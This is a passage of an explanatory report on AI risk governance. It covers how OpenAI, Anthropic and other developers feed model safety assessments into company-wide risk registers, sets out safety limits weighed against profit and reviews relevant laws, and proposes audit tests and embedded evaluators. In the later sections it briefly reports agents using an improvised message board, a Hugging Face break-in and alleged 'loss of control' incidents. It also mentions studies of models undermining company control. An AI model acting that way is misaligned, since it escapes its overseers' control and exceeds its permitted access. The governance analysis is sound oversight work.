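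A company-wide report that comes out every three to six months is too infrequent to inform a decision about releasing a model next week. A single rating for the whole company can also hide one model that is much riskier than the rest, and executives may struggle to know how to respond when the rating changes from "very low" to "low".

A developer therefore needs to check each model and regularly assess the company's total risk. The check gives someone a clear point at which to reject the model. The assessment shows how much risk the company has already accepted, so the next model's risk should be added to that total before anyone decides whether to approve it.

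### How the procedures compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | Mainly one model, or one major change to a model, at a time | All its models together, with updates on individual models in between |
| Where the findings come together | The Safety Advisory Group, which receives a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | A published Risk Report |
| Rule | Crossing any threshold requires safeguards, and then the group judges the residual risk | An overall judgement of each type of risk, weighed against the benefits |
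| Who can challenge the result | The board can reverse a decision, its Safety and Security Committee can review one, and employees can report breaches | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review, and employees can report breaches |

Google DeepMind also has to combine several kinds of evidence. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that it uses automated tests and specialist teams who try to get past its models' safeguards. The company's Gemini documents report content safety separately from advanced capabilities. A model could do well on content safety by refusing to write threats and still be capable of serious hacking, so whoever approves a Gemini release needs to see both results together.

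OpenAI promises to publish more about its tests than about how it makes decisions. For major releases, it says it will publish the scope of the tests, the results for each tracked ability and its reasons for releasing the model. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or to announce when the chief executive has rejected one, so outsiders might never learn that the group had objected to a release.

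Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some details removed, such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. Publishing them makes the overall argument easier to examine than OpenAI's, but the individual decisions behind it can be harder to follow.

It is also unclear how these assessments connect to the rest of each company's risk management. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks mentions an enterprise register. In 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans for an Executive Risk Council, which would oversee its security programmes and regularly check them against the company's policies, contracts and legal duties. These plans were for security, so they don't show whether the same executives would also compare security risks with the findings of a Risk Report.

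## Whether AI safety risks belong in the company-wide register

AI developers keep their enterprise registers private, so outsiders can't check whether safety assessments reach them and can only read the safety frameworks that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None described an established central function that coordinates all of the company's AI risk management. Such a function would normally keep the enterprise register.

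### What the grades measure

The median company scored 20% for risk governance, which covers who makes and who checks decisions about risk. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would score 75%.

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas, including governance. On each criterion, a framework got 0% if it didn't mention the subject, 25% if it covered it partly, 50% if it had a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% if only minor gaps remained. Scores of 10%, 90% and 100% allowed finer distinctions at the extremes. Frameworks scored higher for firm promises than for phrases such as "may consider". One researcher gave the initial governance scores, and two others checked all the scores for consistency between companies.

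The governance score is a weighted average of six parts:

| Part | Weight | Highest-scoring company | Best answer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | G42, 54% | 79% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | OpenAI, 48% | 69% |
| Audit | 20% | G42, 58% | 70% |
| Oversight by the board and other bodies | 20% | Anthropic, 50% | 83% |
| Culture | 10% | Anthropic, 63% | 72% |
| Transparency | 5% | Anthropic and G42, 72% | 85% |
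| All governance | 100% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The central risk function is one of six criteria under advice and challenge, so it makes up only about 3% of the governance score. NVIDIA got 50% on it, Naver 25%, Magic 10% and the other nine companies 0%. Because the criterion has so little weight, the low median mostly reflects other gaps, such as the lack of a risk committee or an executive risk officer.

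Another criterion covers how a company combines its risk information and reports it to senior managers and the board. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 75% on this, but the median was 25%. Amazon, which scored 50%, promises to report any test result above its threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. That should get a dangerous result to executives quickly, but nobody has to compare it with the company's other risks.

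These grades are based on published text, so a company with good private practices scores badly if its document is short. A company can also score well while breaking its promises. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. They also graded whether the documents describe a process, not how good that process is.

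Microsoft scored 0% on the central risk function. But it is a large listed company, and its safety framework refers to its broader corporate governance, including internal audit, so it probably has an enterprise register. The score is better evidence that the framework doesn't explain how AI risks get into that register.

The grades are also out of date for Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers overall. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

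Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and took their criteria from SaferAI's proposal. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came second for governance. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. But a company could lose points for organising itself differently from SaferAI's model.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos and colleagues propose that senior managers own risks and that a chief risk officer run the risk management process without owning any. They also propose a central function to challenge those managers and prepare information for the board, and note that most industries call this function enterprise risk management.

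They also want an always up-to-date risk register that every employee can use. Each row has an owner, the risk before and after safeguards, indicators of danger and of how well the safeguards work, and an action plan. But each row gives the risk level of only the riskiest model, so it would miss the combined risk from the invented developer's eight models.

Campos and colleagues describe a register of risks from AI models, but they don't specify whether it should be part of the company-wide register that also covers lawsuits, fraud and supplier failures.

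### Company loss and public harm

Combining the two kinds of assessment in a single list is difficult because they measure different things. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, which most enterprise registers follow at least loosely, focuses on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper takes its structure from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content, because the main aim in its field is to protect human life.

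The choice can reverse a ranking. Take an AI developer much larger than the invented one, which can lose at most $100 billion because that is what the whole company is worth. It faces two risks this year:

| | Chance | Public harm | Expected public harm | Company's loss | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uses a model to cause a catastrophe | 0.1% | $1,000 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion | $0.1 billion |
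| The company loses a patent lawsuit | 10% | Roughly none | Roughly none | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |

Measured by what the company stands to lose, the lawsuit is twice as important as the catastrophe.

Harm beyond $100 billion doesn't change the company's figure, so a catastrophe ten times as bad would have the same expected loss to the company of $100 million. If the company's value fell to $20 billion, its expected loss would fall to $20 million, although the model would be just as dangerous. The company might lose even less than its full value, since victims might be unable to prove which company's model was responsible.

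A risk matrix also ranks the lawsuit above the catastrophe. On the invented developer's five-band template, both have an impact of 5, but the lawsuit has a likelihood of 3 and the catastrophe a likelihood of 1. Rating impact by public harm wouldn't change the order, because both risks are already in the top impact band, which starts at $10 million.

An experienced risk officer would fairly object that risks which could destroy the company shouldn't be ranked by expected loss. That is why the invented developer put the flaw in its isolation software at the top of its profile. But this approach only ranks the catastrophe equally with everything else that could bankrupt the company, such as a disastrous investment in data centres. It also doesn't tell the board how much to spend on prevention.

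Suppose the company has $90 million to spend. It could redesign a product to cut the chance of losing the lawsuit from 10% to 4%, saving an expected $120 million. Or it could build a safeguard that cuts the chance of the catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.02%. The safeguard would reduce expected public harm by $800 million but save the company an expected $80 million, less than it costs. The redesign is the better choice for the company's own finances, so a risk officer who looked only at company losses would recommend it.

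Insurance causes a similar problem. A policy that covers the company's losses improves its rating without protecting anyone else. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues do not count risk transfer or acceptance as mitigation.

### One register for everything

Campos and colleagues come closest to proposing a single register, because they want one central record under one central function, but they also want a separate limit on harm to society. They don't go as far as ranking all risks together, so the argument for doing that given here is a reconstruction of its best case.

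Safety teams, lawyers and data centres share a budget that the board has only a few hours a quarter to discuss. If safety risks are listed separately from the company's other risks, directors may approve the budget without considering them. Separate lists also make it easier to miss a weakness that could cause several kinds of damage, such as a flaw in isolation software that exposes both customers' data and a dangerous model. The Public Health Agency of Canada faces the same danger because different units manage its enterprise risks and public health risks.

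Under ISO 31000, a company can consider more than its own finances. "Avoid serious harm to the public" can be an objective like any other, with its own column in the register.

The extra column records public harm, but the board still needs to know how to weigh that harm against company profit. If the company pays $100 billion in compensation after the catastrophe, that money is already part of the $1,000 billion of harm, so adding the columns would count it twice. Ziosi and colleagues also think cost-benefit analysis suits such decisions poorly, because the uncertainty is high and some harms can't be priced. The executives who would set the price also gain from the profits, and most of the people who would suffer the harm have no say.

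A supporter of one register could answer that companies already make this trade whenever they decide a safeguard is too expensive, and that writing down the price at least lets someone object to it. Campos and colleagues similarly say that developers without a stated risk tolerance set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and that outsiders mostly can't tell what it is.

That is the best argument for a single ranking, but it depends on probabilities that no one can estimate well. The 0.1% in the example could easily be 0.01% or 1%, so the expected public harm could be anywhere from $0.1 billion to $10 billion. An executive who wants the lawsuit ranked first can therefore choose a defensible probability that puts it there.

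### Safety limits that profit can't override

Campos and colleagues argue for a fixed limit. They also call it a risk tolerance, but define it as the level of risk that society will accept from AI. A developer that can't achieve the safeguards needed to stay within the limit has to stop development until it can. They would prefer regulators to set the limit through a democratic process. In US aviation, for example, the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flight), regardless of how well an aircraft sells.

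Suppose the limit for the catastrophe is a 0.05% chance a year. The developer is at twice that limit, so it has to build the $90 million safeguard or restrict the model, regardless of the lawsuit. It also doesn't need to work out how many dollars of profit equal a dollar of harm.

A team under pressure also has less room to argue with a fixed limit that the company agreed on well in advance. Two days before a launch, a team can usually find reasons to think a particular risk is worth taking.

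However, even the strictest industries consider cost once a risk is below the limit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the usual rule is to reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which depends partly on cost. An AI developer at 0.04% would be within the limit in the example, but would still need a way to decide whether to spend another $50 million on safety.

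AI companies also rarely have such limits. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues call a proxy for risk that often neglects outside conditions, such as how many attackers there are and what they want. Stelling and colleagues found no company that expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. It is hard to tell whether a company has traded away a limit it never quantified.

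A company can also rewrite its own limits. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed several promises in its framework from "would" to "may", including one about notifying law enforcement. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubled rate of progress from its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining why at length. Some of these changes may have been sensible, but they show that a limit that "cannot be traded against profit" holds only as long as the company chooses not to change it. This is a good reason to prefer limits set by regulators.

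People also disagree about whether reducing one risk can make up for accepting another. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a company may accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. They leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole AI model unacceptable. It probably should when the harms fall on different people, since reducing online fraud does not help the victims of an engineered disease. Offsetting is easier to defend when the same people face both risks and the company can measure them in the same way.

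If a separate safety group applies the limits, the board can easily lose sight of them. Directors might learn that every model passed without hearing that one passed narrowly, or that the safeguard it relied on is on next year's list of budget cuts.

### Separate limits with linked entries

A company can keep its safety limits separate and still add a row to the enterprise register for each serious safety risk. The proposals by Campos and colleagues fit this arrangement because they include both a limit on public harm and a central function that informs the board. The details of the arrangement are a suggestion and don't come from any published framework.

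For the large developer, the row might look like this:

| Register column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A customer uses a model to cause a catastrophe with about $1,000 billion of public harm |
| Safety limit | A 0.05% chance a year |
| Safety team's estimate | 0.1%, with a plausible range of 0.01% to 1%; over the limit |
| Company's loss | An expected $100 million a year; at most $100 billion |
| Board's options | Fund more safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it |
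| Not an option | Accept the risk because the model is profitable |
| Owner | Chief operating officer |
| Source | Link to the safety assessment, with its date |

The board sees both measures of the risk, but the company's loss doesn't affect whether the risk is over the limit. Buying insurance would change the fourth row of the table but not the third. Any risk over its limit goes to the top of the enterprise risk profile, whatever its expected cost to the company. Below the limit, directors can weigh the cost of further safeguards against the public harm they would prevent.

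The lower end of the estimate's range, 0.01%, is within the limit, so someone will eventually suggest using it. The company should decide in advance how cautious to be, for instance by requiring the upper end of the range to be within the limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies' thresholds often lack this kind of safety margin.

Keeping two records creates extra work, and the records can become inconsistent. If the safety team raises its estimate in March and the risk office doesn't update the register until June, the board will have an outdated figure for three months. The register should therefore take the estimate directly from the safety assessment instead of storing a copy. The register entry also shouldn't contain technical details that would help an attacker, especially if every employee can read it.

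A more serious objection is that directors who see the profit and the danger side by side will still accept more danger in return for profit. They could raise the limit to 0.1% and approve the model the same day. A register can't prevent this, but the company can make it harder by requiring a separate decision to change a limit, with written reasons, a delay and an outside review. A board that never saw the two figures together could also end up favouring profit, without realising it.

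Linked entries seem the best of these arrangements for a company whose models could cause harm far beyond its own value. The company doesn't have to put a price on a catastrophe, and the people who control the budget still see the safety risks. For a small company whose products could do only limited damage, and which would have to pay for most of it, a single ranked register is simpler and gives nearly the same results.

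### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other independent experts led the drafting for the European Commission. Their *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* describes the code as voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that companies may show compliance in other ways and that the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

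A company that signs the code must assign responsibility for owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, overseeing the whole process, and giving assurance that it works. In the arrangement the code treats as sufficient, executives in charge of work such as research or product development own the risks, and a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. A board committee or another independent body oversees the process. This is close to the three lines model, and it gives safety risks a definite route to the board.

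Ziosi and colleagues report that the code lets companies express those risks as scores, matrices or probability distributions, and that one of its examples multiplies a percentage range by a range of damage in euros. A risk office could copy such a figure straight into its register, but would need to label it as harm to society, because the impact column next to it would probably show harm to the company.

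California's SB 53 gives companies more freedom. Stelling and colleagues explain that large developers must publish a safety framework that covers models used inside the company, and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out, but the law doesn't require a risk officer or a board committee. A risk office that rated a violation only by the fine would put it near the bottom of the register, since $1 million is 0.001% of what the large developer in the example could lose.

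Under SB 53, large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must normally share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director could therefore hear that an engineer is alarmed about a model without receiving the safety assessment the engineer disputes.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a similar framework, and it also lets them design most of their own governance.

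None of the three requires a company to have an enterprise register, or to include AI safety risks in one it already has. A developer could comply with all three and keep its safety assessments entirely separate from its assessments of other risks.

Public disclosure could link the safety team's findings to the company-wide register. Campos and colleagues point out that companies listed in the United States must already describe the risks they face in their annual reports, and they want AI developers to include the risks their products pose to society. The people writing the report would then need the safety team's findings, and directors would have a reason to ask why a danger described to investors was missing from the company's own register.

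## Checking whether the connection works

The invented developer now has a shared template, limits for its teams, a duty executive for urgent reports and a risk office that delivers its quarterly report on time. Its directors still can't tell whether the serious risks its teams know about reach people who can act on them.

A full register is weak evidence that the connection works, because it shows only that people fill in rows. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that staff hadn't patched. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show how sound paperwork can hide failing safeguards. A punctual report is even weaker evidence, because the quickest way to finish one is to copy the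 previous quarter's.

### Five tests

An auditor learns more by following particular risks.

| Test | Evidence needed | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Trace serious team risks up | Team registers, test results, incident tickets, chat messages, committee papers | A risk stopped at some level and nobody recorded why |
| Trace each enterprise risk down | The original team rows, and logs from the safeguards they mention | The entry has no source, or the source has changed since |
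| Count the days from first record to decision | Dated copies of every record | Long waits, or dates that nobody kept |
| Compare ratings before and after each level | Old versions of the registers, with reasons for changes | Nearly all changes are downward, or many ratings sit just under a limit |
| Look up past incidents | Incident and near-miss reports, and the registers as they stood the day before | Nobody had recorded the risk, or it had a low rating, or it never left the team |

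Internal auditors can run all five checks, and so can an outside reviewer if the company hands over the records. A director has less time, but can pick one entry from the enterprise risk profile and ask to meet the person who first noticed the problem. The director can also ask the risk office for the most serious risk it left out of the profile this quarter.

The tests cannot be run if staff overwrite the registers every quarter. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar case in a sample audit finding, where a company had deleted conversation logs before investigators could examine them.

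To trace risks upward, the auditor has to decide for herself which ones are serious, for example by applying the developer's five reasons for escalation. If she looked only at risks that teams had rated high, she would miss any they had underrated. She should also draw part of her sample from test results, tickets and chat messages, because registers alone would miss any risk that nobody registered. A risk passes if it appears in the enterprise register, either alone or in a merged entry that still describes it, or if someone with the authority to leave it out wrote down a reason.

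The auditor should then check whether each risk influenced a decision, since a risk can be reported to the board without changing anything. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or altered a decision, and for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. If a company's models keep crossing capability thresholds but the framework has never changed a decision, she should be suspicious.

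Tracing downward catches different mistakes. The training team has recorded in its row that it replaced its package mirror with a read-only copy, so the auditor asks for network records showing that the new mirror can't reach the internet. For a rating based on model tests, she can check that the company released the same version it tested. Gomez and colleagues propose a cryptographic check that would reveal any change to the model's files. She should also check when each risk was last assessed. In the illustrative register in Gomez and colleagues' paper, three of the five risks have no date of last assessment, and one of those three is tied for the highest rating.

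### How many risks to trace

Suppose the auditor picks 30 serious team risks at random and finds that all 30 reached the enterprise register. That sounds like a perfect result, but the true share of missing risks could still be as high as 9.5%. If 9.5% were missing, each risk she picked would have a 90.5% chance of being one that got through, and all 30 would get through about 5% of the time:

0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05

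So at 95% confidence she can rule out that more than 9.5% are missing, but not that a smaller share are. In a company with 1,000 serious team risks, more than 90 could be missing.

| Risks traced | Missing from the sample | Highest plausible share missing (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

The auditor can conclude even less about any one team from a clean sample. If the 30 risks include six from each of the developer's five teams, up to 39% of one team's serious risks could plausibly be missing from the enterprise register without her noticing. She should take a larger sample from any team she has reason to doubt.

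These figures assume that the company has many more risks than the auditor traces. If it has only 40 serious team risks, and she traces 30 and finds them all, she can be 95% confident that no more than two of the 40 are missing, but she might as well trace the other ten. The figures also assume that she chose the sample herself. If the risk office suggested the 30 risks, finding them all would mostly show that the office knows which of its files are in order.

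### Dates, ratings and incidents

The timing test measures the time from the first record of a risk anywhere, often a chat message or a ticket, to when someone with enough authority decides what to do. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between a team first seeing an agent use an improvised message board and the company blocking the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack.

The average time to a decision can mislead if it covers only finished cases. Suppose the developer's auditor follows ten risks. Executives decided on seven of them after an average of 20 days, and the other three have been waiting for more than 150 days. The reported average would be 20 days, which leaves out the three risks that matter most. It is better to report the share of all risks still undecided after a fixed time, such as 30 days. The auditor should also record the date each risk reaches each level, because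 50 days in a team's own backlog and 50 days on an executive's desk need different remedies.

The auditor compares ratings by counting how many went up and how many went down at each level. Suppose the risk office and executives changed 12 ratings last year and lowered 11 of them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance of lowering at least 11 would be about 1 in 315. This doesn't prove that anyone acted in bad faith, since the reductions may correct for teams exaggerating risks to get a bigger budget. The written reasons for the changes and later events should help to settle it. Ratings that cluster just below a limit are harder to explain innocently. If the limit is 5% and four revised estimates have come out at 4%, someone should ask to see the calculations.

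Past incidents give the most direct test, because the auditor knows that the risk was real. For each incident or near miss, she asks whether anyone had recorded the risk beforehand, what rating it had, and how far up the organisation it had been reported. A single incident doesn't prove that a low rating was wrong, because events with a 5% chance do happen, so she needs to look at several risks together. If ten independent risks each have a 5% chance of occurring in a year, three or more of them will occur in only about 1% of years. Three incidents among those ten would therefore suggest either that the ratings were too low or that the risks had a common cause.

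Outsiders sometimes supply the list of incidents to check. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation, but OpenAI's directors could look up each of the 80 incidents in the company's registers before a court rules on it.

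### Noticing drift between audits

A connection that passes every test may still weaken within six months. To address this, NIST recommends a repeating cycle in which managers monitor their safeguards and risks, evaluate whether the results are still acceptable, and make adjustments if they aren't.

Quinn and colleagues use two kinds of measure. A key performance indicator shows how well a safeguard is working, and a key risk indicator helps predict whether the risk will exceed its tolerance. In one of their examples, a company must patch critical flaws in its most important systems within 14 days. The performance indicator is the percentage of flaws patched. The leading risk indicator is the number of important systems still unpatched after 10 days, and the lagging one is the number still unpatched after 15. A company needs both measures because it could patch 98% of its flaws and still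 be exposed through the other 2%.

The same design works for the connection itself, although Quinn and colleagues don't apply it that way. The developer could require a decision on every serious risk within 14 days of the first record. It would then count the risks still undecided after 10 days, when there is time to hurry, and after 15 days, when the company has broken its own rule. Other useful signs of drift include:

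- the share of register rows that nobody has changed for two quarters
- the age of the estimates behind each enterprise entry
- the proportion of changed ratings that went down
- the number of risks that staff report outside the regular cycle

The last of these is hard to interpret. If reports fall from 20 a quarter to 5, the company may have become safer, or its staff may have stopped reporting problems. An auditor can find out by checking whether tickets and chat messages also mention fewer problems.

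Quinn and colleagues say managers should monitor a risk more often if it changes faster than they currently check it. They also say a company that has to disclose its risks every quarter needs to take its lower-level registers through the whole cycle at least that often.

When an indicator crosses its limit, leaders can change the indicator, the limit or how they respond to the risk. Changing the limit is the easiest way to make a warning go away. If decisions start to take 20 days and leaders respond by allowing 21, the indicator will be within its limit even though decisions are slower than before. Leaders therefore need to give written reasons for changing this limit, as they would for changing a safety limit.

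### Internal audit at an AI developer

In a December 2025 paper produced through the AI Governance Taskforce of the non-profit Arcadia Impact, Gomez and colleagues consider how a frontier developer could set up an internal audit team. They divide the team's possible work into three layers.

| Layer | What auditors would check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour, and whether safeguards block harmful answers | Findings go out of date quickly, and the work needs scarce specialists |
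| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | Auditors learn whether the company would detect a failure, but not how often failures happen |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions and escalation | Oversight can look sound while technical safeguards fail |

The connection between team assessments and the enterprise register belongs mainly to the governance layer, which Gomez and colleagues consider the cheapest to audit and the slowest to go out of date. But an auditor who examined only that layer could repeat the Equifax mistake, so she also needs evidence from the systems that the registers describe.

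The company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or keep a chief audit executive and bring in specialists for particular audits. Employees know the company best and can see confidential information without it leaving the company, but the public may not trust a company that audits itself. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, must be sent sensitive data, and may be selling the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think combining the two offers the best balance, though it takes more coordination. A company can also change its approach later. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

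Access is less of an obstacle for these tests than for most audits of AI companies. Auditors can trace a risk from a team to the board without seeing the model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which are the most dangerous thing to share. They mostly need interviews, incident records and internal messages. Gomez and colleagues rate this material as medium to high in sensitivity, and say that without it auditors can confirm that a policy exists but not that anyone follows it.

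Timing is a bigger problem. Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days. An annual audit would cover about three releases at once. Gomez and colleagues suggest faster reviews of six to eight weeks after a serious event, and automated checks for evidence that a computer can collect. The dates in the timing test would be a good place to start automating.

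The proposal is sensible, but Gomez and colleagues base it on auditing standards and experience in other industries. They don't report a trial at an AI developer, so their claims about benefits are predictions. They also acknowledge that a developer may struggle to find people who understand both auditing and AI. Someone who moves from the safety team would understand AI, but might audit safeguards she had designed.

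### Outside reviewers

Anthropic's Risk Reports each cover many models, so an outside reviewer of a report can look beyond a single model. Under section 3.6 of its policy, Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. Anthropic must also commission a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

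The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The comments cover whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and whether the public redactions are reasonable. This is a serious check on Anthropic's argument, but a reviewer who works from the report may not discover a risk its writers never heard about, such as the classifiers that didn't run on contractors' conversations.

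Anthropic also promises to commission a separate outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That is closer to an audit of the connection, but it excludes "substantive outcomes", so it could miss a risk that went through every required step and still got the wrong rating.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, could see much more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It gives the examples of whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo tests AI models for a living, so it has an interest in getting this access, but the summer's incidents support its argument.

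In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give such evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is an awkward choice because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie.

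OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce has a six-week pilot reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is analysing models during training. This work is valuable and goes well beyond testing a finished model, but none of the assignments, as the organisations and ITPro describe them, involves following a team's finding up to the board.

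The terms would make that difficult anyway. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer whose warning led to no action might well stay silent under that rule. Without the Slack messages, an assessor can't find the first record of many risks, so the timing test can't start from the right date.

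OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet the September pledge. He seems right on both points. Apollo did at least secure the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers will be able to tell what it couldn't check.

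The White House accord of September 2026 comes closest to covering the whole route. Its signatories agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the reports of both. Those reports should therefore reach directors without depending on the managers who run the models. However, National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards meeting the accord, although they are much narrower than an audit of the company's controls.

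The companies have since agreed dates with the government. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for the board committee to meet by the same date. As of early December 2026, neither deadline had passed.

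Illinois's SB 315 will require audits, but only from 2028. Until then, developers will largely decide how much an auditor can see. A board committee that wants to know whether the connection works could use its first meeting to ask the new auditor to choose 30 serious team risks and report what happened to each one.
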